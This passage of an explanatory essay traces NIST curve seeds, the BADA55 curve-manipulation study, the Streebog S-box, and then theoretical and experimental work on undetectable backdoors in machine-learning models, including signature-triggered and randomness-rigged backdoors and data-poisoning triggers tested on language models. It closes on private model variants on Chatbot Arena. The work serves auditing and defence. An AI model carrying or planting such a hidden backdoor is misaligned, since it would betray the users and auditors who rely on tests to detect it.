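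The skipped candidates are harder to explain. Under the known rules, 21 candidates in the six runs were good enough to publish, but only ten appeared. Valsorda suggests that the program may have used up some numbers by calling the same generator while checking candidates, but the gaps are irregular. Alternatively, a bug may have made a check fail half the time. He found no explanation that fits well. If somebody skipped candidates deliberately, they gained few extra choices, because P-256 was the second valid candidate in its run, and P-384 and P-521 were the first in theirs.

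According to Owen, the seed for one binary curve, B-163, also remains unexplained. Three of its five 32-bit blocks begin with a 1 bit, which never happens when a 31-bit output is written in 32 bits. All 20 blocks of the other four binary-curve seeds that Valsorda listed in 2023 begin with 0.

Most of the base points, the published starting points that users multiply by their secret numbers, are also unexplained. However, a designer cannot weaken a good curve by choosing a special base point. If discrete logarithms were easy to compute relative to some point W, anyone could compute them relative to another base point P by finding two logarithms relative to W and dividing one by the other. Some uses still need protection against a chosen base point. In 2020, for example, researchers showed that Windows let certificates supply their own base points, which allowed attackers to sign malicious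 programs under Microsoft's key.

### How much freedom the clock left

Valsorda's generous estimate is that the designer could choose from just under 2^30 possible curves, which is ample for finding one with Scott's one-in-a-million flaw. The chance of finding a curve with a flaw is about 63% if the flaw affects one curve in a billion, and about 0.1% if it affects one in 2^40.

The search would also have cost money. The 1998 program that Bernstein and Lange cite found 16 curves with a prime number of points in 52 hours, or one every three and a quarter hours. At that rate, finding a million valid curves would have taken 370 PCs running for a year, which the NSA could easily have afforded. Finding all 2^30 would have taken 400,000 PCs running for a year, which might have been a significant expense even for the NSA. A designer who could recognise the flaw before counting points would have needed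 far fewer PCs.

All six timestamps fall between 7:52 a.m. and 9:52 p.m. in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. This is consistent with a person starting the program by hand, but six is a small sample, and a careful forger would have avoided times in the middle of the night. The runs that produced several curves provide better evidence against rigging. Anyone who chose the 18 May timestamp to rig P-192 would have had little control over the other two curves from that run, so rigging several curves at once would have been much harder than rigging one.

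Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, declared that Solinas had found the seeds in good faith. That is probably true, but the reconstruction doesn't prove it, and neither would recovering the joke have, for the same reason. The reconstruction shows which program produced the seeds and what number started it, but not that August 1997 was the only attempt, or even that the clock was right. It is still better evidence than the joke would have been, because a known period contains a limited number of seconds, whereas people can keep inventing sentences. Choosing this generator over others adds some freedom, but probably only a few bits.

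The NSA could have provided all this in 1999 by printing one nine-digit number next to each seed. Instead, people spent years wondering about the curves. Koblitz and Menezes trusted them but still recommended moving to others, partly because of public perception. Valsorda now says he would personally choose the NIST curves over Curve25519, Bernstein's competing design. His recommendation comes late, since new standards designed to resist quantum computers are due to replace both.

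### Could the NSA have known of a weak class?

Rigging a curve also requires a weakness that the designer knows and the public does not. Koblitz and Menezes argued that any such weakness would have to affect implausibly many curves. For a 256-bit prime there are about 2^257 essentially different curves, of which about 2^249 have a prime number of points. If the NSA could break one in 2^40 of those, it would need to try about 2^48 seeds to find a weak one, and the weak class would contain about 2^209 curves. They thought it "highly unlikely" that outside researchers would have missed such a large family since 1997.

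The traced seeds raise that figure to about 2^219 curves. A designer with only 2^30 valid curves to choose from could expect to find a weak one only if at least one curve in 2^30 were weak.

Bernstein and Lange reject the inference that a large class of weak curves would be easy to find. They write that researchers discover weak curves by studying possible attacks, not by testing examples, and that some of the known weak classes are tiny. If only one curve in 2^30 were weak, testing random curves would almost never reveal it. They also point out that the people best able to find such attacks have mostly worked on other topics. They are right that size alone isn't enough, but the long public failure to find any new weak class over prime fields is better evidence against a hidden weakness, although it also reflects how hard people have looked.

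In 2017 they described a search that needs far fewer weak curves. It uses an isogeny, a map between two curves with the same number of points, which can convert a discrete logarithm problem on one curve into a problem on the other. The standard curve doesn't have to be weak itself if the designer can find an isogeny from it to a weak curve. The designer lists curves generated from hashed seeds and known weak curves separately, then looks for a curve on each list with the same number of points. For P-256, the number of points could be any of about 2^122 primes, so two lists of 2^61 curves would probably contain a match. Finding that many curves with a prime number of points means searching about 2^70 curves.

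This search was worrying because it could suit a backdoor that only its maker can use, like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. An ordinary weak curve would endanger American users as soon as a foreign agency discovered the same mathematics, which is one reason Koblitz and Menezes doubted that the NSA would want one. They conceded that they had overstated the technical difficulty, but estimated that the search would take at least 2^86 elementary operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange replied that half a million Pentium II chips could have done the search in a year for a few hundred million dollars, about a tenth of the agency's budget.

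This dispute has no practical importance because the clock limits the hashed seeds to at most 2^30 valid curves. To expect a match, the designer would need 2^92 weak curves on the other list, and nobody could have compiled such a list in 1997. The NSA could still have known of a flaw affecting at least one curve in a billion or so and tried enough clock readings to find a flawed curve, but public research would then have to have missed the flaw for nearly three decades. This is very unlikely, though the case against it now rests more on the state of mathematics than on the record of how the NSA chose the seeds.

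New mathematics could still change the assessment of the NIST curves. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement named no algorithm, so it gives no reason to think that the NIST curves are weaker than other curves of the same size.

### The Russian S-box

Reconstruction has also cast doubt on designers' accounts of their choices. The Russian standards Streebog, a hash function, and Kuznyechik, a cipher, use the same S-box, a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers said they had generated tables at random and kept one that met certain security criteria. In 2016 Alex Biryukov, Léo Perrin and Aleksei Udovenko showed that a much smaller hidden structure could produce the table, and Perrin found a simpler and stranger one in *Partitions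 in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019).

Mathematicians can add and multiply bytes by rules under which 16 of the 256 form a smaller number system. Multiplying the 15 non-zero members of that system by different constants divides the 255 non-zero bytes into 17 multiplicative groups of 15. Adding different constants to all 16 members divides the 256 bytes into 16 additive groups of 16. Perrin found that under the S-box, 16 of the 17 multiplicative groups each go entirely into a different additive group. There are about 2^1684 ways to arrange 256 bytes in a table, and almost none have this property, so trying random tables until one met the usual criteria would not have produced the S-box.

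So the designers' account of the table is wrong or seriously incomplete. Perrin had no attack that used the structure, and a designer might want a structured table for an innocent reason, such as making it cheaper to build into a chip. But designers would normally document such a reason. Solinas's account was wrong too, but there the investigators found an ordinary program that left its user little room to cheat. In the Russian case they found a deliberate structure that the designers had presented as random, and outsiders still don't know what it was for.

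## The BADA55 curves and the limits of nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

The traced seeds limited the NSA to about a billion possible curves, but outsiders took decades to discover that limit. Other standards authors had tried to avoid doubts about their own curves by deriving them from famous numbers or by always taking the smallest number that would work. Bernstein and colleagues estimated how much choice each rule leaves. They found that an author who starts from a number such as e and follows a procedure that looks fixed can still choose from more than a billion curves.

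### A saboteur's view of standards

*How to manipulate curve standards* is a satire written as advice to a saboteur called Jerry, who wants the public to adopt a curve that he secretly knows how to break. BADA55 Crypto's *Papers and slides* (2017) dates the project's first talk to May 2014. In the July 2014 version, Bernstein and colleagues covered curves with no explanation, curves from a published seed and curves from a natural constant. They added two stricter rules in September 2015.

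In their model, users adopt a curve if it passes the known security checks and comes with a justification they find acceptable. The more justifications they would accept, the more curves Jerry can search. The team had no secret flaw to plant, so it used a harmless pattern as a stand-in: the string BADA55, which can appear in a curve's coefficients when they are written in hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits). Anyone who can get the public to accept a curve with a rare pattern can do the same with an equally rare flaw.

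Nobody knows how rare a secret flaw would be. The BADA55 researchers calculated what share of curves chosen without regard to publicly known attacks would be vulnerable to each attack. The results ranged from one in five to fewer than one in 2^100.

| What the public accepts | Example | Curves the author can choose from | Chance of finding a one-in-a-million flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any curve that passes the known checks | French and Chinese government curves | No practical limit | Near certain |
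| A curve hashed from a published seed | NIST P-256 | As many as the author can afford to compute | Near certain |
| A curve hashed from a natural constant | Brainpool | About 2^20 tried, over 2^30 estimated | 65% with 2^20, near certain with 2^30 |
| The smallest numbers that meet stated criteria | Microsoft's NUMS curves | 294,912 | 26% |
| The fastest curve that meets stated criteria | Curve25519 | Fewer than 960 | Under 0.1% |

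The last column applies the formula for N private tries and treats the options as independent.

The French cybersecurity agency and China's commercial cryptography office both published curves without saying how they chose them. To show how someone could exploit that freedom, the BADA55 researchers took 78 minutes on one processor core to generate a curve that passed every known check. Its main coefficient repeats the digits 5AFEBADA55ECC almost to the end.

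With a published seed, Jerry has to try one seed after another, as Scott feared. The team looked for a seed whose hash began with BADA55EC, which happens once in about four billion tries. It also required the curve to pass stricter security checks than most standards use, which only about one curve in 33,000 passes. A cluster of 41 graphics cards found a suitable seed for a 256-bit curve within seven hours, and that seed looks like any other random number.

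### How innocent choices multiply

Cryptographers had accepted natural constants for years. The hash function MD5 uses sines, SHA-1 uses square roots and the cipher RC5 uses the golden ratio. The cipher NewDES uses a table derived from the US Declaration of Independence.

The team's first example of this kind starts from cos(1), and every step in its derivation sounds reasonable. MD5 had already used sin(1), so cos(1) is not an unusual choice. SHA-3 replaces the ageing SHA-1, and a plain counter replaces a more complicated search. Yet the string BADA55 appears in the middle of the curve's first coefficient. The team originally called this a one-in-a-million property, but Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, pointed out that the string could have appeared anywhere in the coefficient, which makes the odds about one in 2^17, or one in 136,000.

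The team had searched through procedures instead of seeds. It allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten variants of one hash function, nine ways of attaching a counter, six input lengths, two byte orders, eight ways of dividing the hashing between the two coefficients, and about three ways of turning a number like 2.718... into bits. These short lists multiply to roughly 900,000 procedures, so several were bound to produce the string by chance. The team estimated that varying the prime and the shape of the curve as well would raise the total above 2^30.

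The team published a second curve, derived from e, that also contains BADA55. With only one example, readers could have suspected that the team made a few curves, looked for any amusing word in them and claimed afterwards to have wanted that one.

These figures depend on what the public would accept, which the team inferred from past standards without surveying anyone. But even if the public rejected nine out of ten of the procedures counted for natural constants, more than 80,000 would remain. The team also found that people who saw one finished procedure noticed only a few of the choices in it and could not believe that there were a million alternatives.

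### The Brainpool curves that nobody checked

Brainpool, a German consortium, published its curves in 2005. It criticised NIST for not explaining its seeds and promised curves that anyone could verify. Its procedure hashes digits of e to get a curve's two coefficients, counting upwards from those digits until a curve passes the security checks.

Ten years later the BADA55 Research Team (2015), as Bernstein and his co-authors called themselves, programmed this procedure and found that it produced Brainpool's 512-bit curve but none of the six smaller ones. A later internet specification of the curves included a different procedure, which does produce all seven. The first two drafts of that specification, in 2007 and early 2008, contained no procedure. Its authors added one after Hal Finney asked for it, but did not mention that it differed from the standard. By September 2015 Brainpool had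 published no correction, and the team found no discussion of the mismatch on Brainpool's website.

The difference is small. If a candidate for the second coefficient fails a preliminary test, the 2005 procedure looks for a new first coefficient, whereas the working procedure keeps the first and tries another candidate for the second. Nothing suggests that Brainpool rigged its curves. Switching between two such similar procedures would have given it very little extra choice, and miscommunication between a programmer and an editor would explain the mismatch just as well.

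The 256-bit curve also has a visible repetition. The last 24 hexadecimal digits of its first coefficient are the first 24 digits of its second, because the procedure hashed the same input twice. Bernstein and Lange noticed this in 2013, and Johannes Merkle, who co-wrote the internet specification, admitted that it was "unfortunate".

Unlike NIST, Brainpool explained where its seeds came from, but its published procedure did not reproduce most of its curves. People trusted the curves as verifiable anyway, and the BADA55 team concluded that the public had apparently never tried to verify them. Someone may have tried without saying so, but the published derivation protected nobody until someone ran it and reported the result.

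### Rigid curves and the freedom they leave

*Rigidity*, a page on Bernstein and Lange's curve-rating website SafeCurves, sorts methods of generating curves into four levels. A method is "trivially manipulatable" if the author can publish any curve, and "manipulatable" if it has a large unexplained input such as a seed. It is "somewhat rigid" if the unexplained details give the author few bits of control, and "fully rigid" if the author has explained everything. In 2013 the Brainpool curves counted as somewhat rigid. After finding at least 20 bits of freedom in procedures like Brainpool's, Bernstein and Lange suggested that their criterion should perhaps exclude such procedures.

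Curve25519 counts as fully rigid. Bernstein chose its prime, 2^255 − 19, because arithmetic is fast modulo a prime just below a power of two, and he chose the equation y² = x³ + Ax² + x for speed as well. He then took the smallest A that met his security requirements, 486,662. Two smaller values, 358,990 and 464,586, failed only a requirement meant to exclude the theoretical possibility that a user's secret key might equal a certain prime. Even if Bernstein had added that requirement after seeing those two curves, it would have given him only three curves to choose from.

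An author can also choose which criteria to minimise. In 2014 Samuel Neves wrote on a mailing list that he did not see why the same manipulation would fail with fully rigid curves, and Perrin agreed that the line between "somewhat" and "fully" rigid was less sharp than the others. The following year the team tested this on the NUMS curves, which Microsoft researchers had proposed as the smallest that met their criteria. The researchers had described their process as free of opportunities for manipulation. The team collected arguments, many of them from the Microsoft proposal itself, for different prime lengths, prime shapes, curve equations, security conditions and meanings of "smallest". Combining these options gave 294,912 curves.

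That figure is less well supported than the one for natural constants. It counts four security levels as options, although a committee would normally settle the level before anyone proposed a curve. Fixing the level reduces the total to 73,728, which still gives about an even chance of finding a one-in-100,000 flaw. The team also produced no example, because a coefficient cannot both be the smallest possible and contain BADA55.

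Requiring the fastest curve leaves far fewer options, since rivals can run the software and measure its speed. The team estimated that fewer than 80 primes could compete and that an author could argue for about 12 combinations of security criteria, which gives the limit of 960 options. Bernstein had an interest in this result because the rule favours his own curve. But readers can check the list of primes, and the team deliberately made its estimate for this rule too high rather than too low.

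Gil (2015), in *How rigid is rigid enough?*, made a similar count for larger curves. He found 22 plausible fast primes and six ways of choosing a curve for each, or 132 combinations. He also identified a known property rare enough to matter at that scale, which is resistance to some attacks that make badly written software calculate on a related curve, called the twist. Only about one in 50 curves of this size with a prime number of points has this resistance. An author who understood these attacks before anyone else could easily have picked a combination that gave a resistant curve, or one that gave a vulnerable curve. Designers now check for this weakness, but they can't check for unknown ones. Gil supported rigidity but left open whether it was enough. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that narrowed the choice to a single curve.

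### Agreeing on the procedure first

Jerry's options help him only if he can see which curve each one produces. If the procedure is fixed before the seed exists, he has to choose blindly. In January 2014 David McGrew of Cisco suggested hashing US share prices from a future date. Merkle (2014), in *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, doubted that this would convince people. Some would suspect that the rule was written after the prices came out, whatever the records showed. Critics could still ask why it used one hash function over another.

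A trusted timestamp answers the first objection about as well as anything can. Merkle's point about hash functions matters much less when nobody can predict the seed, because an author gains nothing by choosing SHA-512 over SHA-3 if he can't predict the curve either will produce. But he could still write a rule that admits only curves from a class he knows to be weak, so readers have to examine what the rule allows.

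Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015), in *Trap Me If You Can*, put the idea into practice with the Million Dollar Curve. They published hashes of their design and seeding rules, and took the seed from lottery draws in several countries, so that a cheat would have to manipulate several independent draws. This works only if the last draws fall close together, because an insider at a lottery that drew well after the others would know their results and could choose his own to produce a seed that suited him.

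*The importance of rigidity in cryptographic standards* (Baignères, 2016) compared this with a scheme by Arjen Lenstra and Benjamin Wesolowski, which feeds public tweets and a webcam image of a university car park into a deliberately slow hash function. Anyone can influence the outcome by tweeting, but Twitter users can delete their tweets, and it is hard to measure how unpredictable the data are. The randomness of lottery results is easier to measure, at about 5,000 bits a week, and nobody can halt the process once the list of draws is public. The tweet scheme also produces several curves a day, and a standards body that picked the day afterwards would have the freedom to choose that the scheme was meant to remove.

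Bernstein responded to the lottery proposal by citing the conviction of an insider who had planted hidden software on the computer that drew a US lottery's numbers. Maxwell (2016), in *Million Dollar Curve*, had thought of the same case and preferred to combine secrets from several respected people with data from the Bitcoin network. He saw two remaining ways to bias such a scheme. Its designers could slant the rule for using the random value, or a participant who disliked the emerging result could claim to have lost his secret. Maxwell thought it best to avoid nothing-up-my-sleeve schemes altogether, partly because people argue about them endlessly. Baignères accepted that no source of public randomness would satisfy everyone, but thought that proposals like these set a minimum for future standards.

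### Counting plausible alternatives

Designers still advertise scripted derivations. *Selmer-Inspired Elliptic Curve Generation* (Bhowmik, 2025) proposes publishing a full transcript of each curve's derivation, which is based on a technique from number theory. Bhowmik still chooses the hash function, a text label, the seed and the formula that mixes the results. The paper's only transcript is for a toy curve with a prime of 100,003. That curve has 99,711 points, which is 81 times a prime, but the paper's own rules require the number of points to be a prime multiplied by 1, 2 or 4.

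*ECCFROG522PP* (Duarte Melo, 2026) presents a full-size curve and says that its design "deliberately minimizes discretionary choices". The seed is the text "ECCFrog522PP|v1". The paper doesn't explain why the seed has that form, why the hash function is BLAKE3, or why the equation contains −9x where most standards have −3x. Each alternative would have needed its own search, and the search for the published curve took about 60 hours on a desktop computer. A thousand such searches would have taken that computer about seven years, but a modest cluster could have finished them much sooner.

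The script also leaves out an important check. The coefficient comes from candidate number 1,294,798, supposedly the first acceptable one, but the paper's checklist covers only that candidate, not the earlier ones. Extrapolation from the point counts of Bernstein and colleagues suggests that roughly 2,000 earlier candidates had a prime number of points, as the design requires. Those candidates may have been rejected because their twists were not secure enough, but the paper does not state what standard the search applied to twists. A reader can therefore follow every step of the checklist without learning how many curves the author could have published, though none of this suggests bad faith.

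To work out how much freedom the author had, a reader has to list the decisions in the derivation, estimate how many options the author could have defended just as plausibly for each, and multiply those numbers. The count is partly a matter of judgement, and people who see only the finished product tend to guess far too low.

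## Undetectable backdoors in trained models

Someone who doubts an elliptic curve can list the decisions behind it, but a neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can give a separate reason for each one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor in a model that no feasible test will find. For one family of learning methods, the trainer can do this while running the prescribed program on the prescribed data, just by controlling the program's random numbers. A customer who wants to rule this out needs evidence of where the random numbers came from.

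In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but this won't reveal wrong answers on very rare inputs. Snoogle could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as a different last digit in the requested amount, turns a rejection into an approval. Snoogle could then charge applicants to tell them which change to make.

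### What undetectable means

A backdoor in this sense consists of two procedures. One trains a model and also produces a secret key. The other uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. Since training involves random choices, both honest and backdoored training can produce many different models. A test A receives one model without knowing which kind of training produced it, and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

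|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1]|

is negligible. A test that always outputs 1 catches every backdoored model but also accuses every honest one, so its difference is zero. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that works like the length of a key. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and the reciprocal of every other power of n.

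A backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring its accuracy would be an efficient test. The definition also needs a stated honest training procedure, because without one a tester has nothing to compare the model with.

The guarantee describes what happens as n grows, so a customer cannot use it to work out how large n has to be in practice. It also assumes that the tester has neither the key nor any input altered with the key.

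### Testers who can only query the model

Many outside evaluators of commercial AI can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor from these evaluators in any model. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on this assumption.

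The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. No efficient tester can find an input on which the two models differ, so a benchmark of any size would give both the same score. Seeing existing altered inputs would not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

The bank cannot rely on a little more training to destroy the backdoor. The same paper proves that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

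Somebody who can read the weights may still detect this kind of backdoor by finding the part of the network that checks signatures, but they couldn't use the backdoor.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The paper's other main result covers testers who see everything, including the model's design, its weights and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The model takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and calculates a yes-or-no answer:

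h(x) = sign[w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

Each g is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve), and each b is a random number between 0 and 1. The program draws all of these at the start, and training adjusts only the weights w₁ to wₘ.

A dishonest trainer draws the g's from a different distribution that depends on the secret key. No efficient test can distinguish this distribution from the normal one. The key is a list of d numbers, most of them zero. Adding it to an input reverses the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the answer.

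The trainer does everything else honestly. The customer can supply the data and choose how to fit the weights, and may even choose a method designed to resist manipulated inputs. Even if the trainer then hands over the complete model and all the random numbers, no efficient test will reveal the backdoor. Publishing the random numbers is therefore not enough, because the customer also has to know how the trainer drew them.

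The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. One of these problems is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. Anyone with an efficient test for the backdoor could use it to solve the lattice problems. The theorem also requires that the trained model not be almost evenly balanced between yes and no on the input in question. A similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block, assumes instead that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network.

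For an input of a million numbers, the theorem allows a key that changes only 100 of them, although changing fewer numbers also makes the tester's lattice problem easier. But the key is the same for every input, so if the bank caught an altered application and also had the original, it could subtract one from the other to recover the key.

### Deeper networks and language models

Goldwasser and colleagues called the random-features result a proof of concept. Choudhary and colleagues point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) that the result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of an ordinarily trained model.

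In July 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the theory to some deep networks, again by changing only the random numbers in the first layer. The backdoor makes a model treat two very different inputs as almost identical, which could cause a security system to miss something it should flag. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair.

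The 2022 random-features backdoor is undetectable, but it doesn't give its owner this advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the planted one.

The new result holds only if the first layer is random, shrinks the input and stays fixed during training. The later layers must also roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, even a tester with unlimited computing power can achieve a difference of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 1% if the layer shrinks a million numbers to a hundred. The team's demonstration used small pictures of clothing and shrank 784 numbers to 256, for which the formula gives 57%, which is hardly any protection. The team left a precise estimate to future work.

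A tester with unlimited computing power could find a key by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't prove that the trainer planted a backdoor, because honestly drawn first layers almost always have such keys too. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the risk depends on whether somebody knows the key. A trainer who knows it could prove authorship by revealing it, since anyone could then run the model on two inputs and check that the outputs nearly coincide. That would show who trained the model, but not how they made their other choices.

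Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the 2022 construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. Collins works at an NSA laboratory. The tests are weaker evidence of undetectability than the theorem, which covers every efficient test, but the implementation shows that the construction can be built in practice.

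Today's language models do not meet the conditions of these theorems, because their training normally changes the weights throughout the network. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive such training. A 2024 paper that Bogdanov and colleagues discuss extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far from practical, and even its honest models must contain scrambled programs. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two papers from May 2026 on image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a proof that depends on a hardness assumption, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* gives experimental evidence that its backdoor survives several defences.

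None of these papers reports such a backdoor in a deployed language model. If the theorems did apply to language models, failing to find a backdoor would be poor evidence that a model had none. But a developer that controls the whole training process has simpler ways to hide unwanted behaviour, and may not need a backdoor that evades every conceivable test.

### Backdoors planted through training data

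A simpler way to plant a backdoor is to add training examples that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the model has to learn that rule from the examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the model can learn such a rule, a defender can feasibly work it out too.

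Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 labelled examples and it learns to recognise triggers. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises them about equally well. If the rule that identifies triggers is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a harder rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing, even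 though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the attacker averaged 79% to 90% and the defender 80% to 88%.

The defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko also tried searching a backdoored model for likely triggers. The search produced good enough examples when a trigger had to contain up to eight particular strings, but most runs failed when it had to contain ten. The theorem is about reconstructing a rule from examples, not discovering that a model has a backdoor.

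The proof also assumes that the secret rule affects the model only through the labels. It doesn't cover a trainer who edits the weights directly or rigs the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 results. If outsiders could check all of a developer's training data but not its random numbers, they still couldn't rule out a cryptographically hidden backdoor.

### Evidence from the training process

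Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor. Cryptographic proofs can show that a trainer ran a particular program on particular data, but they don't remove the risk if the trainer also picked the random numbers. The paper suggests that the customer could supply those numbers or that the trainer could prove it drew them properly. Alternatively, a group of servers could generate them jointly, using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

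A customer who supplies the random numbers can rig them. A bank could plant a backdoor in its own loan model this way and blame Snoogle if anyone discovered it. A randomness beacon would protect both sides. Snoogle would commit to its program and data, wait for the beacon's next value, and use a standard generator to expand that value into all the random numbers it needed.

Checking this would be easy for random Fourier features, because the g's and b's are still in the finished model. Anyone with access to it could recompute them from the beacon value and compare. The same check would work for the fixed first layer in the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied. For those networks, even a seed the trainer picked alone would help, provided the generator's output was as good as random. As with a hashed Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, redrawing the seed would not give the trainer a key, because finding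 one for an honestly drawn first layer is infeasible under their assumptions.

Language models are much harder to check, because training overwrites the initial weights. A developer can publish the seed that produced them, but outsiders cannot recover those weights from the finished model, so to check the seed they would have to repeat the training or verify a proof of it. Repeating a large run takes about as much computation as the original, and rounding differences can make even an honest repetition end with different weights. An auditor could instead repeat a few randomly chosen stretches between copies of the model that the developer saved during training. But the auditor would have to allow for rounding differences, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide something within that allowance.

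A proof would remove the need to repeat the training run, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself, though they hope the technology will improve. They are more worried about customers who rely on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power. The trainer then also chooses the program and perhaps the data, so a proof that it followed its own procedure does little to show that the procedure was honest. Companies that develop their own language models are normally trainers of this kind.

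### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a customer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. In its example, a tax authority buys a model to spot fraudulent returns. The seller knows that a small change in how a taxpayer writes an address will make the model pass a fraudulent return.

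The idea comes from earlier research on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers on a clock with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user can calculate x + y by picking a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three answers is wrong at most about 15% of the time, so the final result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has tampered with the answer to one particular sum gains almost nothing, because the program is hardly ever given that sum directly.

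A similar method works for a model that predicts a quantity with a nearly linear relationship to its inputs. The customer queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates to that input, and takes the median of several attempts. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, and the customer needs no new labelled data. But extrapolation magnifies small errors, so with 1,000 input variables, the method can guarantee a prediction to within $100 only if the model is accurate to half a cent on most inputs.

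An older defence adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper found that this works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the amount of noise can make the backdoor respond to a larger change. A trainer can also corrupt the answers to all inputs close to a chosen one. The newer method avoids this by querying points across the whole range of inputs.

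The customer doesn't have to trust the model's maker and can measure the model's accuracy on a small sample. The method assumes that the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial one or a shallow decision tree. If a method like this worked for models in general, it would matter much less who had chosen the random numbers. But the correct answers to the questions people ask language models have no known pattern of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether broader patterns that would allow such cleaning are common in real data.

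## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

A company that develops a language model usually produces several finished variants and has to choose one to release. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, companies can test many variants in private and publish only the score of the one they release. Meta apparently tested 27 in early 2025, shortly before launching Llama 4. Readers who don't know how many variants a company tested can't work out how much luck has inflated the published score.

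### How Arena ranks models

Anyone can type a question on Arena's website. Two models answer it without showing their names, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena doesn't simply count wins, because beating a strong opponent should earn more than beating a weak one, and not every pair of models meets. Instead it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a positive strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

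π_i / (π_i + π_j).

Arena estimates the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them into scores. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The method assumes that the votes on each model are a fair sample of its performance. A company breaks that assumption if it tests several variants and shows only the best result.

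### Llama 4 and the 27 variants

Meta's launch announcement for Llama 4, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. The downloadable Maverick was a different version. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted. Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid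 customised models and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported how many other variants Meta had tried. They assembled records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta and 10 to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

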